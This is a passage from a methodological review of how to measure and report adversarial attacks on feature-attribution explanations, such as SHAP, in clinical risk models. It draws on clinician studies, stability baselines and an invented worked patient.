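Some systems show more on request. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, describe a hospital system that recommends an insulin dose and shows ten explanation items only if the clinician clicks "Expand explanation". K is 10 for clinicians who click and 0 for the rest, so studies of such systems should also report how many click. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals and concluded that a quick overview with optional detail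 may suit them best. That design needs separate scores for the overview and the detail.

The items that a study scores should match the items on the screen too. If the worked patient's screen adds up each variable's attributions over the four hours, these are the results:

| Variables shown | Clean display | Attacked display | Signed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate + | Lactate + | 1 |
| 2 | Lactate +, heart rate + | Lactate +, systolic pressure + | 0.5 |
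| 3 | Lactate +, heart rate +, systolic pressure − | Lactate +, systolic pressure +, heart rate − | 0.33 |

A screen that shows only the top variable would hide this attack completely. A screen that omits plus and minus signs would hide the reversals, because a flag for an abnormal reading doesn't show whether that reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### What clinicians ask of an explanation

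Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

The clinicians wanted to know which variables drove a prediction to compare them with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model. In intensive care, they wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction. They expected the model to fit the patient's clinical picture, and they found an explanation useful if it helped them decide what to do next. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, doesn't help if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

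Most of these wishes correspond to something a study can measure:

| Wish | Measurement | Result for the worked patient |
|---|---|---|
| See which variables matter | Overlap of the displayed lists | All three variables remain |
| See whether each raises or lowers the risk | Share of displayed variables that keep their sign | One of three |
| See what changed, and when | Hours by which each variable's largest attribution moved | Lactate by one hour, the others by none |
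| Know what to do next | Share of clinicians who choose a different next step after reading the attacked explanation | Unknown without asking clinicians |
| Recognise the patient | Share of displayed items that clinicians judge consistent with the chart | Depends on the readings |

Work on insulin dosing shows why direction needs its own measurement, though Tonekaboni and colleagues don't list it as a separate wish. Three endocrinologists reviewed explanations for 40 cases without knowing which of two versions of the method had produced them. In the original version, 89.8 percent of the items named a feature that affects the dose, but only 63.3 percent also had the right direction, and 52.5 percent had the right direction and a suitable size. Even without an attack, more than a quarter of the items named a relevant feature but got its direction wrong.

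Tonekaboni and colleagues also ask for consistency, meaning that a change in the prediction should noticeably change the explanation, and that the explanation should otherwise vary only for clinical reasons. Explanation-preserving attacks violate the first requirement, and prediction-preserving attacks violate the second.

An explanation's agreement with the patient's state is the hardest property to score, because an attacker also wants a false explanation to look right. A study by He and colleagues built medical rules into the explanation method, which raised the share of items with the right direction to 79.8 percent. The new explanations may describe the model better, or they may hide flaws in the model's reasoning.

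Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, found that an explanation can rely more on clinical guidelines yet agree less with the prediction model. They compared two ways of getting a language model to explain a mortality prediction, using 14 cases. The method that relied more on guidelines (0.76 against 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) had less overlap with the prediction model's top three SHAP features (0.08 against 0.17). Whether clinicians find an explanation consistent with the chart should be measured separately, because an attacked explanation is more dangerous if they find it consistent than if they find it absurd.

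The interviews are limited evidence. Most of the Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning, and both studies recorded what people said about explanations of a hypothetical or prototype system. The wider research rarely involves clinicians. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of the heart, only 11 percent of which relied on feedback from healthcare professionals to evaluate explanations. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, found one clinician-centred evaluation among 24 imaging studies.

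### Grouping features that carry the same message

The lowest oxygen saturation in the first 24 hours was among the most influential features in Zhu and colleagues' mortality model. Another model might use the minimum, mean and latest saturation as separate features. These usually rise and fall together, so attribution can shift between them without changing the conclusion that the patient is short of oxygen.

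In this invented example, attack A moves 0.5 from the minimum saturation to the latest, and attack B moves it to creatinine, a marker of kidney function:

| Feature | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum oxygen saturation | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean oxygen saturation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latest oxygen saturation | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Creatinine | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
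| **Top-2 overlap, separate features** | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Top-2 overlap, grouped features** | – | 1 | 0.5 |

Attacks A and B look equally strong when features are compared separately. The three oxygen saturation attributions sum to 0.6 both before and after attack A, so oxygen and respiratory rate remain the top two. After attack B, their sum falls to 0.1, and a doctor would start thinking about the kidneys.

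Summing the values in a group preserves the explanation's total, but positive and negative values can cancel. If an attack changed the minimum to +1.0 and the latest to −0.5, the group would still total 0.6 while the screen showed two contradictory findings. When the screen lists the features separately, a study should report both the grouped and ungrouped scores.

Forming the groups from a table of correlations can hide what an attacker is trying to do. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that a misleading explanation can replace race with features that correlate with it, such as zip code. If an auditor had put race and zip code in one group, the replacement would count as no change. Grouping systolic pressure with pulse pressure could likewise hide a reversal of their signs.

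A better test is whether clinicians would draw the same conclusion from either feature. Even two oxygen saturation features can lead to different conclusions. If the minimum was 82 percent last night and the latest reading is 97 percent, moving attribution from the minimum to the latest reading makes a past problem look current. Clinicians should therefore define the feature groups before anyone runs the attack, and separate features whose timing would affect treatment.

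### A clinician-weighted score

The measurements above can be combined into one score if clinicians state how much each kind of change matters. The following version is a new construction that nobody has tested with clinicians:

H = Σ u_g × ℓ_g

Here g is a variable or a group of features, u_g is its clinical importance, and the weights u_g add up to 1. The loss ℓ_g depends on what happened to that variable on the screen:

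- 0 if its direction and timing are the same
- 0.3 if its direction is the same but its largest attribution moved to a different time
- 0.6 if it appeared on the screen or disappeared from it
- 1 if its direction reversed

H is 0 if the message is unchanged and 1 if every variable's direction is reversed. A variable's direction is the sign of its summed attributions, and its timing is the hour with the largest absolute attribution.

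For the worked patient, suppose the screen shows all three variables and the clinicians give lactate and systolic pressure a weight of 0.4 each and heart rate a weight of 0.2. Lactate still raises the risk, but its peak moved from hour 4 to hour 3, so it adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Systolic pressure and heart rate both reversed, so they add their full weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which brings H to 0.72.

The other two attacks on this patient from earlier sections get much lower scores:

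| Attack | Signed top-3 overlap | Sign-flip score F | Clinician-weighted score H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Everything one hour earlier | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two smallest values reversed | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

The signed overlap doesn't distinguish the original attack from the shift in time, and F doesn't detect the shift at all. H ranks the three attacks in an order that a clinician might accept, but only because the chosen losses imply that order. With weights of 0.8 for lactate and 0.1 for each of the others, the original attack would score 0.44. It would still rank above the shift in time because, as long as a reversal counts for more than a change of timing, it does at least as much damage to every variable. Weights for individual hours, as in the time-weighted overlap, could replace the fixed loss of 0.3.

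The clinicians who use the display should set the weights, separately for each decision it supports. A doctor choosing between fluids and a blood pressure drug might give systolic pressure much more weight than a doctor deciding whether to move the patient to another ward. Several clinicians should set their weights independently, before they see any results, and the researchers should report the range of scores these weights produce. The people who designed the attack or the defence should not set the weights. An auditor would need different weights, including a high one for race, even though no doctor would treat race as a finding to act on.

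Asking clinicians may still give the wrong weights, because people don't always know what influences them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how closely they followed the advice that came with it.

### Decisions when the advice is wrong

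Most experiments on explanations and clinical decisions test whether an explanation helps clinicians use good advice or reject bad advice. When the advice is wrong, the fault is in the prediction, and an accurate explanation might expose it. A prediction-preserving attack makes the explanation false but leaves the prediction unchanged. The experiments on wrong advice show how much clinicians rely on explanations, but they are only indirect evidence about such attacks.

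The largest of these studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases on their own and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray regions the model had used.

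Accuracy without a model was 73.0 percent. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps accurately showed what the biased models relied on, and some highlighted features that were clearly medically irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted bones instead of lungs. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but many clinicians clearly did not use the heatmaps to reject the advice. An attacker who changes a prediction might therefore gain little from making the explanation look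 convincing.

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI system's recommended dose, and some with the AI dose plus a list of the most important features. Compared with no advice, the AI dose alone shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 ml per hour, and the AI dose with the feature list shifted them by 85. The vasopressor shift was the same with and without the list. If showing the list made no measurable difference to the dose, changing its contents might not either. But doctors may pay more attention to the explanation of a risk score, because they have to work out the treatment themselves, whereas here the AI recommended an exact dose.

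Clinicians do reject advice that is bad enough. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which are much easier to spot than a biased diagnosis.

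The explanations don't seem to have alerted the physicians. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of them looked. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average against 704 for safe advice, but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each of the four explanations on the screen got 94 fixations on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. The list of important features got the least attention of the four for its size. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look at the patient's monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice. If that is typical, physicians could also miss a mismatch between an altered record and the bedside monitor.

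Other results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5 to 87.7 percent accuracy with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so they could not test whether an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

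### Decisions when the explanation is misleading

No published study appears to have recorded what clinicians decided after seeing explanations altered by an adversarial attack. The closest experiment, part of the insulin study, used explanations that the researchers had falsified themselves.

In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant. For ten more cases, He and colleagues shuffled the contributions among the features and had experts check that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians still saw the AI's dose, and nobody told them that the explanations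 were faulty.

The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors did worst. This is the best available evidence that a false explanation can do harm even when the recommendation stays the same. Purely reshuffling the contributions also keeps their total the same, as any attack on SHAP that preserves the prediction must.

The researchers, however, made sure that their explanations were implausible, whereas an attacker would try to produce a plausible one. Doctors might reject an implausible explanation and lose faith in a good dose, or accept a plausible one and treat the wrong problem. The measure of benefit also combines dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so some of the decline could come from doctors who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it. Ten cases and eight doctors are too few to separate these effects.

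Lakkaraju and Bastani tested plausible but misleading explanations on 41 law students rather than on clinicians. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote three sets of rules that each reproduced at least 97 percent of its decisions. They showed each student either the model or one of the rule sets and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

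| What the students saw | Race and gender | Prior jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Not shown | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | Not shown | Not shown | 70% |
| Rule set 2 | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | Not shown | Shown | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large, and the students' reasons confirm that race and gender drove their answers. Adding the factors they wanted to see made little difference as long as race and gender were visible. This suggests that a single item can outweigh all the others, which a score like H handles badly because it is a weighted sum. A study could separately report whether an attack added or removed any item that would decide the matter alone.

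The students judged a whole model before deployment, while a doctor at the bedside reads an explanation of one patient's risk. The result is therefore more relevant to a hospital committee that approves software than to that doctor. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore several explanations of the same model, only one trusted it. A committee may therefore be harder to fool if it can ask its own questions.

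### Whether harm requires a changed decision

One could argue that an attack on an explanation does harm only if it changes a decision, because a patient who gets the same treatment is no worse off if the reason shown on the screen was wrong. The dosing experiment supports this view, since doctors prescribed much the same with and without the feature list. If so, a signed overlap of 0 shows only that harm is possible, and the share of decisions that changed is the result that matters. Researchers would have to compare that share with ordinary disagreement between physicians, which is considerable. In the eye-tracking study, physicians' fluid doses before any advice differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour.

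Explanations also have uses beyond the immediate decision. Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni et al. saw them as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A doctor who gives the right drug but records a false reason may mislead whoever treats the patient next. Auditors use explanations as evidence, so if an attack hides the role of race, the audit has failed even if no patient's treatment changed.

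Clinicians judge a model's reasons separately from its conclusions. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (2024), experts assessed a model's diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease and milder impairment. In 14 percent of their answers, they considered the prediction correct but the reasons wrong. Explanations may also affect trust without clearly improving decisions. In the insulin study, clinicians' average confidence was 7.79 out of 10 with the AI's dose alone and 8.49 with the dose and an explanation, but the explanation did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. False reasons that look plausible might raise confidence just as much.

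The narrower view is reasonable for estimating the harm to one patient from one decision, but not for judging whether a hospital can rely on a system. A study can serve both purposes by reporting changes in the displayed message separately from changes in decisions.

An experiment on decisions would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could show clinicians the worked patient's 29 percent risk with either the clean or the attacked explanation, chosen at random, and ask what they would do next and why. Clinicians who get the attacked explanation should also get the altered record, since they might notice something wrong in the record. Suppose 30 percent of clinicians would start a drug to raise blood pressure after the clean explanation and 40 percent after the attacked one. The researchers would need about 350 clinicians in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference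 at the usual 5 percent significance level.

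## Telling an attack from ordinary instability, and reporting the result

Many explanation methods rely on random numbers, so they can produce different explanations for the same patient. All the scores so far treat the clean explanation as fixed, as does an experiment that shows clinicians either a clean or an attacked explanation. Suppose a hospital reruns SHAP on the unaltered record of the patient in the worked example. The attribution for heart rate falls from 0.40 to 0.34 at hour 4 and rises from 0.30 to 0.36 at hour 3, and nothing else changes. Heart rate at hour 3 now ranks third, replacing heart rate at hour 4.

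| Measure, compared with the first clean explanation | Rerun, no attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Signed top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0 |
| Time-weighted signed top-1 overlap | 1 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.08 | 1.65 |
| Sign-flip score F | 0 | 0.35 |
| Clinician-weighted score H | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The unsigned overlap is the same for a harmless rerun and for an attack that reversed the signs of two variables. The other measures differ between the two here, but a rerun can also reverse signs, and only a no-attack baseline shows how often that happens.

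### Retrained models in two Australian hospital datasets

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, measured this kind of movement in clinical models using two datasets. One covered adults on hospital wards, and the models predicted whether a patient would trigger a red-flag alert for deterioration in the next eight hours. The other covered children's hospital stays, and the models predicted readmission within 30 days. They explained gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with SHAP, and also explained the network with deep Taylor decomposition, which produces only positive values. To account for randomness in training, they ran each algorithm five times.

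The table gives the share of factors whose SHAP attributions had the same sign.

| | Leading factor | Top five factors | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Deterioration | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The sign of the leading factor was very stable, but the signs of lower-ranked factors were much less so. If an attack on the readmission models had left a sign agreement of 0.75 among the top five factors, it would have changed the signs no more than this ordinary variation did.

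The 0.41 is surprisingly low, because two random signs match half the time. Perhaps a sign counted as a match only if all five runs agreed, or many features had an attribution of exactly 0 in some runs. It is also unclear how far the figures reflect differences between the trees and the network as well as differences between runs.

These figures are a suitable baseline when an attacker replaces the model, because retraining also replaces it. They overstate ordinary instability when the attacker alters a patient's record instead, because the model stays fixed and retraining contributes nothing to the change.

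Brankovic and colleagues also compared explanation methods for individual patients. They counted methods as agreeing only if their lists of top factors contained exactly the same factors, in any order, so sharing two of the top three counted as disagreement. For deterioration, the methods agreed on the top factor in 84 percent of cases, the top two in 20 percent and the top three in under 3 percent. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor in 55 percent and the top two in under 1 percent. Agreement on the top factor for deterioration fell to 82 percent when the researchers treated different summaries of one vital sign, such as the latest and the minimum oxygen saturation, as the same factor. This drop is odd because merging factors can't reduce agreement on the same cases.

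The researchers' clinical collaborator advised against scoring whether features had exactly the same rank. Vital signs depend on one another, so the top features can vary between explanations that describe the same illness. For example, low oxygen saturation, fast breathing and a high oxygen flow can all indicate failing lungs, and a clinician would learn little from which one ranked first. This is a good reason to reject exact ranks, and it also makes the 3 percent figure look less alarming. The team used Spearman correlation over all features instead, but groups of features that clinicians define in advance would probably address the collaborator's objection better.

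Explanations can agree between runs and still be wrong. For correctly predicted deteriorations, the researchers checked whether the top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alert. It matched in 48 percent of cases for the trees with SHAP, 69 percent for the network with SHAP, and 73 percent for the network with deep Taylor decomposition. Much of the gap arose because the trees' top factor was often length of stay, which can't trigger an alert. Among cases whose top factor wasn't administrative, the match rate was 75 to 80 percent for every method.

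### Repeated runs on a fixed model

SHAP replaces each measurement it hides, usually with values from a sample of other records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and drew five samples of 100 records, which gave ten pairs of explanations per case. They set a threshold for disagreement by simulating random rankings. With one type of neural network, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 30 percent of comparisons on a diabetes dataset of 392 people, and in 49 percent on a large credit dataset.

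Euclidean distance, with its own threshold, flagged almost none of these comparisons. Tiny changes can reorder attributions that are nearly equal. Researchers who measured their baseline only with Euclidean distance would therefore conclude that SHAP was stable, even though the list on the screen often changed.

The feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs on the diabetes data, but in only 70 percent on the credit data. High confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation either, since explanations of confident predictions on the credit data sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

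*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reports an apparently contrary result. Conti and colleagues ran each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. SHAP gave practically identical attributions every time on a diabetes dataset, but not on a heart disease dataset. The two studies appear to use versions of the same diabetes data, with eight features. Eight features have only 256 combinations, so the software can try them all, and the choice of comparison records is probably the only remaining source of randomness. Hwang and colleagues redrew those records for each run, while Conti and colleagues seem to have kept them fixed. Since both procedures could be described as rerunning SHAP, a study should state which parts of the calculation it repeated.

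Using fixed comparison records, or a compact summary of them, makes the explanation more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues summarised the records by clustering them, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on the credit data, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full training data by more than the threshold in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons.

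Conti and colleagues also offer a way to decide how much of a ranking to trust. They estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution over repeated runs and measure how far two distributions overlap:

d = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves at each point) ÷ (area under the higher one)

A distance of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means no overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the length of the longest list of top features in which every pair has a distance of at least a set threshold. The paper uses a threshold of 0.9. By its formula, two normal distributions with the same spread reach that distance when their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

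Suppose each attribution for the patient in the worked example varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two features would then need a gap of 0.13 to be ranked reliably. At hour 4, the absolute attributions of lactate (0.8) and systolic pressure (0.5) are far enough apart, but those of systolic pressure and heart rate (0.4) are not, so k is 2. This means only that lactate reliably ranks above systolic pressure. The definition doesn't compare second place with third, so heart rate could still replace systolic pressure in the top-2 list.

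Conti and colleagues also propose a second version of the test, which is more useful for top-K overlap because it compares every feature on the list with every feature off it. In this example, only a list of one feature would pass, so any top-3 overlap for the worked patient would need a rerun baseline below 1.

### Natural noise in the imaging study

In their tests on medical images, Repetto and colleagues also made three changes that can occur without an attacker: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. These are the results for skin images with ResNet50:

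| Change to the image | SmoothGrad: density agreement | SmoothGrad: SSIM | SmoothGrad: Euclidean distance | Grad-CAM++: density agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 | 0.62 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 0.83 |
| Speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 0.83 |

For SmoothGrad, the deliberate attack and three natural changes to the image had almost the same effect on all three measures. This may be because SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on an untouched image would also differ. If those two runs had a density agreement of about 0.78, the attack would have had no effect beyond that noise. Grad-CAM++ adds no random noise, and the attack clearly damaged its explanations more than any of the natural changes did.

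The study's results don't include a comparison of two clean runs, so this remains a guess. The samples also differ, since the researchers attacked 100 random images but applied the natural noise to the whole test set of 2,005. The resemblance is weaker on other networks. With ConvNeXt, the attack lowered SmoothGrad's density agreement to 0.60, while reduced contrast lowered it to 0.67. With VGG16, the attack lowered it to 0.67 and speckle noise lowered it to 0.51. Randomness in SmoothGrad can't fully explain the results for these networks, and rerunning the method on 100 untouched images would show how much randomness contributes.

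Comparing an attack with natural noise also can't show how skilled the attacker was, because the noise could change a pixel by more than the two brightness levels the attacker was allowed. The attack also had to leave each prediction unchanged, whereas JPEG compression changed many of them, reducing ResNet50's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77. The comparison is still useful for checking whether ordinary image handling already disturbs explanations as much as an attack would.

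### Three comparisons on the same patients

To isolate the attacker's contribution, a study can compare the clean explanation with three others for every patient:

1. **Rerun.** Explain the unaltered record again with new random numbers.
2. **Random noise.** Change the record at random within the attacker's limits, discard any change that moves the prediction outside the tolerance, and explain the result.
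3. **Attack.** Let the attacker choose the change under the same limits.

Suppose the average top-5 overlap is 0.90 when the explainer is rerun on the same record, 0.70 after a random change to the record, and 0.50 after an attack. The explainer's randomness accounts for the first 0.10 of lost overlap, changing the record at all for the next 0.20, and the attacker's skill in choosing what to change for the last 0.20. Reporting only the overlap after the attack would make the attacker seem responsible for the whole loss of 0.50.

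The subtraction is only a rough guide, because overlap can't fall below 0. If random noise alone lowered overlap to 0.10, even a perfect attacker could lower it by only another 0.10. That small difference would reflect a very unstable explanation and wouldn't show that the attacker is harmless.

The noise should match the attack in total size, in the number of cells changed and in the maximum change allowed per cell, and it should leave cells without a measurement alone. Matching the total size is not enough, because an attack that changes three readings by a lot could have the same total as noise that changes 900 cells by very little.

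The attack and the random comparison must also use the same number of attempts. If the attacker tried 1,000 altered records and the best of 1,000 random changes reached an overlap of 0.55, then 0.15 of the last 0.20 would come from the number of attempts and only 0.05 from how the attacker chose the changes. When the explainer is random, the search may also pick a record whose score was extreme only by chance, so the final score should come from a new run of the explainer that the attacker didn't see.

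What to repeat depends on what the attacker can change:

| The attacker changes | The baseline repeats |
|---|---|
| The patient's record | The explainer on the same record, then on randomly altered records |
| The model | Training, with the same data and new random numbers |
| SHAP's comparison records | The random draw of those records |

The baseline should also match the attack in whether the prediction changes. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, test stability with counterfactuals, which are plausible records close to the original that receive a different prediction from the model. Their SHAP attributions have a different total, so at least some of the attributions must change. Counterfactuals are therefore a reasonable baseline for attacks that change the prediction but a poor one for attacks that preserve it. The test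 does hold SHAP's comparison data fixed and explain the model's output in log-odds, so neither choice can cause a difference by itself.

Rerunning the explanations is practical for small models. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases with ten features, or roughly ten seconds each, so five reruns for 100 patients would take less than an hour and a half. In Conti and colleagues' experiments, a few runs usually gave about the same stability estimates as 50 runs, although five runs overstated stability on one dataset. Some methods need no reruns. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, computes its values exactly, so with fixed comparison data the first overlap is 1.

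All of this assumes that the researcher has both the clean and the altered record. A hospital that receives an altered record has nothing to compare it with. It can rerun the explainer and add noise to the record, but an unstable result might come from tampering or from the patient's leading factors being nearly tied in importance.

### Uncertainty and the worst-affected patients

If an attack succeeds for 60 of 100 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 50 to 69 percent. A second attack that succeeds for 50 of 100 might be just as good. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling patients. It doesn't cover how the success rate might change with a different cut-off, a different hospital or a retrained model.

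Testing both attacks on the same patients can give stronger evidence of a difference between them than their success rates alone. Suppose that, of 100 patients, both attacks succeed for 45, only the first for 15, and only the second for 5. The success rates are 60 and 50 percent. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If instead both succeed for 25, only the first for 35, and only the second for 25, the rates are the same, but a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A study should therefore publish the results for each patient, or at least the number of patients for whom both attacks, only the first, only the second, and neither succeeded.

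Five reruns yield ten pairs of explanations per patient, but Hwang and colleagues point out that the pairs are not independent because they share runs. Several predictions from one hospital stay are not independent either. Treating 100 patients with ten pairs each as 1,000 observations makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Averaging each patient's results before calculating the intervals avoids this.

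An average hides the worst-affected patients, so a study should also report the tenth percentile of the overlap, below which the worst tenth of patients fall. It should compare this figure with the tenth percentile for clean reruns, which will also look bad. Comparing each patient with their own reruns is better still, because an overlap of 0.6 may be normal for someone with several nearly equal factors but very unusual for someone with one dominant factor. If the worst results cluster among the sickest patients, the study should report those patients' results separately.

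Finding no vulnerable patients in a sample does not show that there are none. If an attack fails for all 100 patients in a sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, it would succeed for 60 patients a year on a ward that admits 2,000.

### Weak attacks that flatter a system

A failed attack can mean that the explanation is robust or that the attacker searched badly. For example, many attacks follow the gradient, but a decision-tree model's output is flat between its thresholds and jumps at them. An attack that estimates the gradient from tiny changes to the input will therefore get zero almost everywhere, and the model will get an almost perfect robustness score even if its explanations are not robust.

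Randomness in the explainer can also hide weaknesses. An attack on SmoothGrad that bases each step on a single noisy estimate may not move consistently in a useful direction, but an attacker could average many estimates before each step. Repetto and colleagues raised the limit on changes to each pixel from 1 to 16 brightness levels and found that SmoothGrad's explanations stayed relatively stable. This could be because SmoothGrad is robust or because the attack searched poorly.

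Some checks help show whether an attack is working properly. Giving the attacker more steps and more starting points should eventually stop improving the result. If it doesn't, the search ended too early. The attack should also do more damage than the most damaging of many random changes. With no limit on the changes, it should be able to wreck almost any explanation, and if it can't, it is probably broken. When a study tests several attacks, it should report the most damaging result for each patient, since a real attacker would pick whichever works. A study that tests a defence should use an attacker who knows about it.

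### A model report

The following report describes an invented study of 100 patients.

- **Goal:** change the five factors on the clinician's screen as much as possible without changing the risk score. The attack is untargeted.
- **Access:** the attacker knows the model and the explainer, and can alter measured values but not the model or SHAP's comparison records.
- **Limits:** with each variable scaled from 0 to 1, a total change of at most 0.5 and at most 0.1 in any cell. The score must round to the same whole percentage, and a clinician reviews a sample of altered charts.
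- **Search:** 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points, with a new explainer run for the final score.
- **Success:** a signed top-5 overlap below 0.5. The researchers fixed this cut-off before the attack because only about 1 percent of clean reruns fell below it in a separate group of patients.
- **Failures:** the search found no acceptable record for six patients. They count as failures, and their scores come from a clean rerun.
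- **Clinicians' decisions:** not tested.

| Result | Rerun | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned top-5 overlap, mean | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Signed top-5 overlap, mean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Signed top-5 overlap, tenth percentile | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Time-weighted signed top-3 overlap, mean | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Sign-flip score F, mean | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Clinician-weighted score H, mean | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
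| Successes out of 100 (95% interval) | 1 (0–5%) | 22 (15–31%) | 60 (50–69%) |

The attack succeeds on 60 percent of explanations, but random noise also pushes 22 percent across the cut-off, more than a third as many. The attack lowers the unsigned overlap by 0.08 more than noise does and the signed overlap by 0.20 more, so the damage it adds comes mostly from reversing the direction of factors that stay on the screen.

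Leaving out the six failures would raise the success rate to 64 percent. The effect is larger for attacks that fail more often. If an attack finds an acceptable record for only 20 of 100 patients and succeeds for 15 of those 20, its success rate is 15 percent, but leaving out the other 80 patients would raise it to 75 percent.

An explanation that falls below a cut-off set from reruns has changed more than almost any clean explanation changes by itself. This doesn't show that a clinician would notice the change.

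In 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a more general checklist for any study that relies on feature attributions. Its ten items fall into three groups. The first defines the question, including the model and the exact output being explained, the features and how the display transforms them, and the baseline. The second defines the method, including how it represents a missing feature, how it samples, which mathematical rules it satisfies, its random seeds, and its approximation error. The third covers evidence, including at least one test of whether the explanation depends on what the model learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and a statement of known weaknesses.

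The model report needs most of these items as well. A change of sign, for example, would be hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and whether the attributions are in log-odds or probabilities. But the checklist doesn't require an attacker's goal, a budget, a count of failed attacks or any evidence from clinicians, so a study could complete all ten items and still report only a single success rate. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

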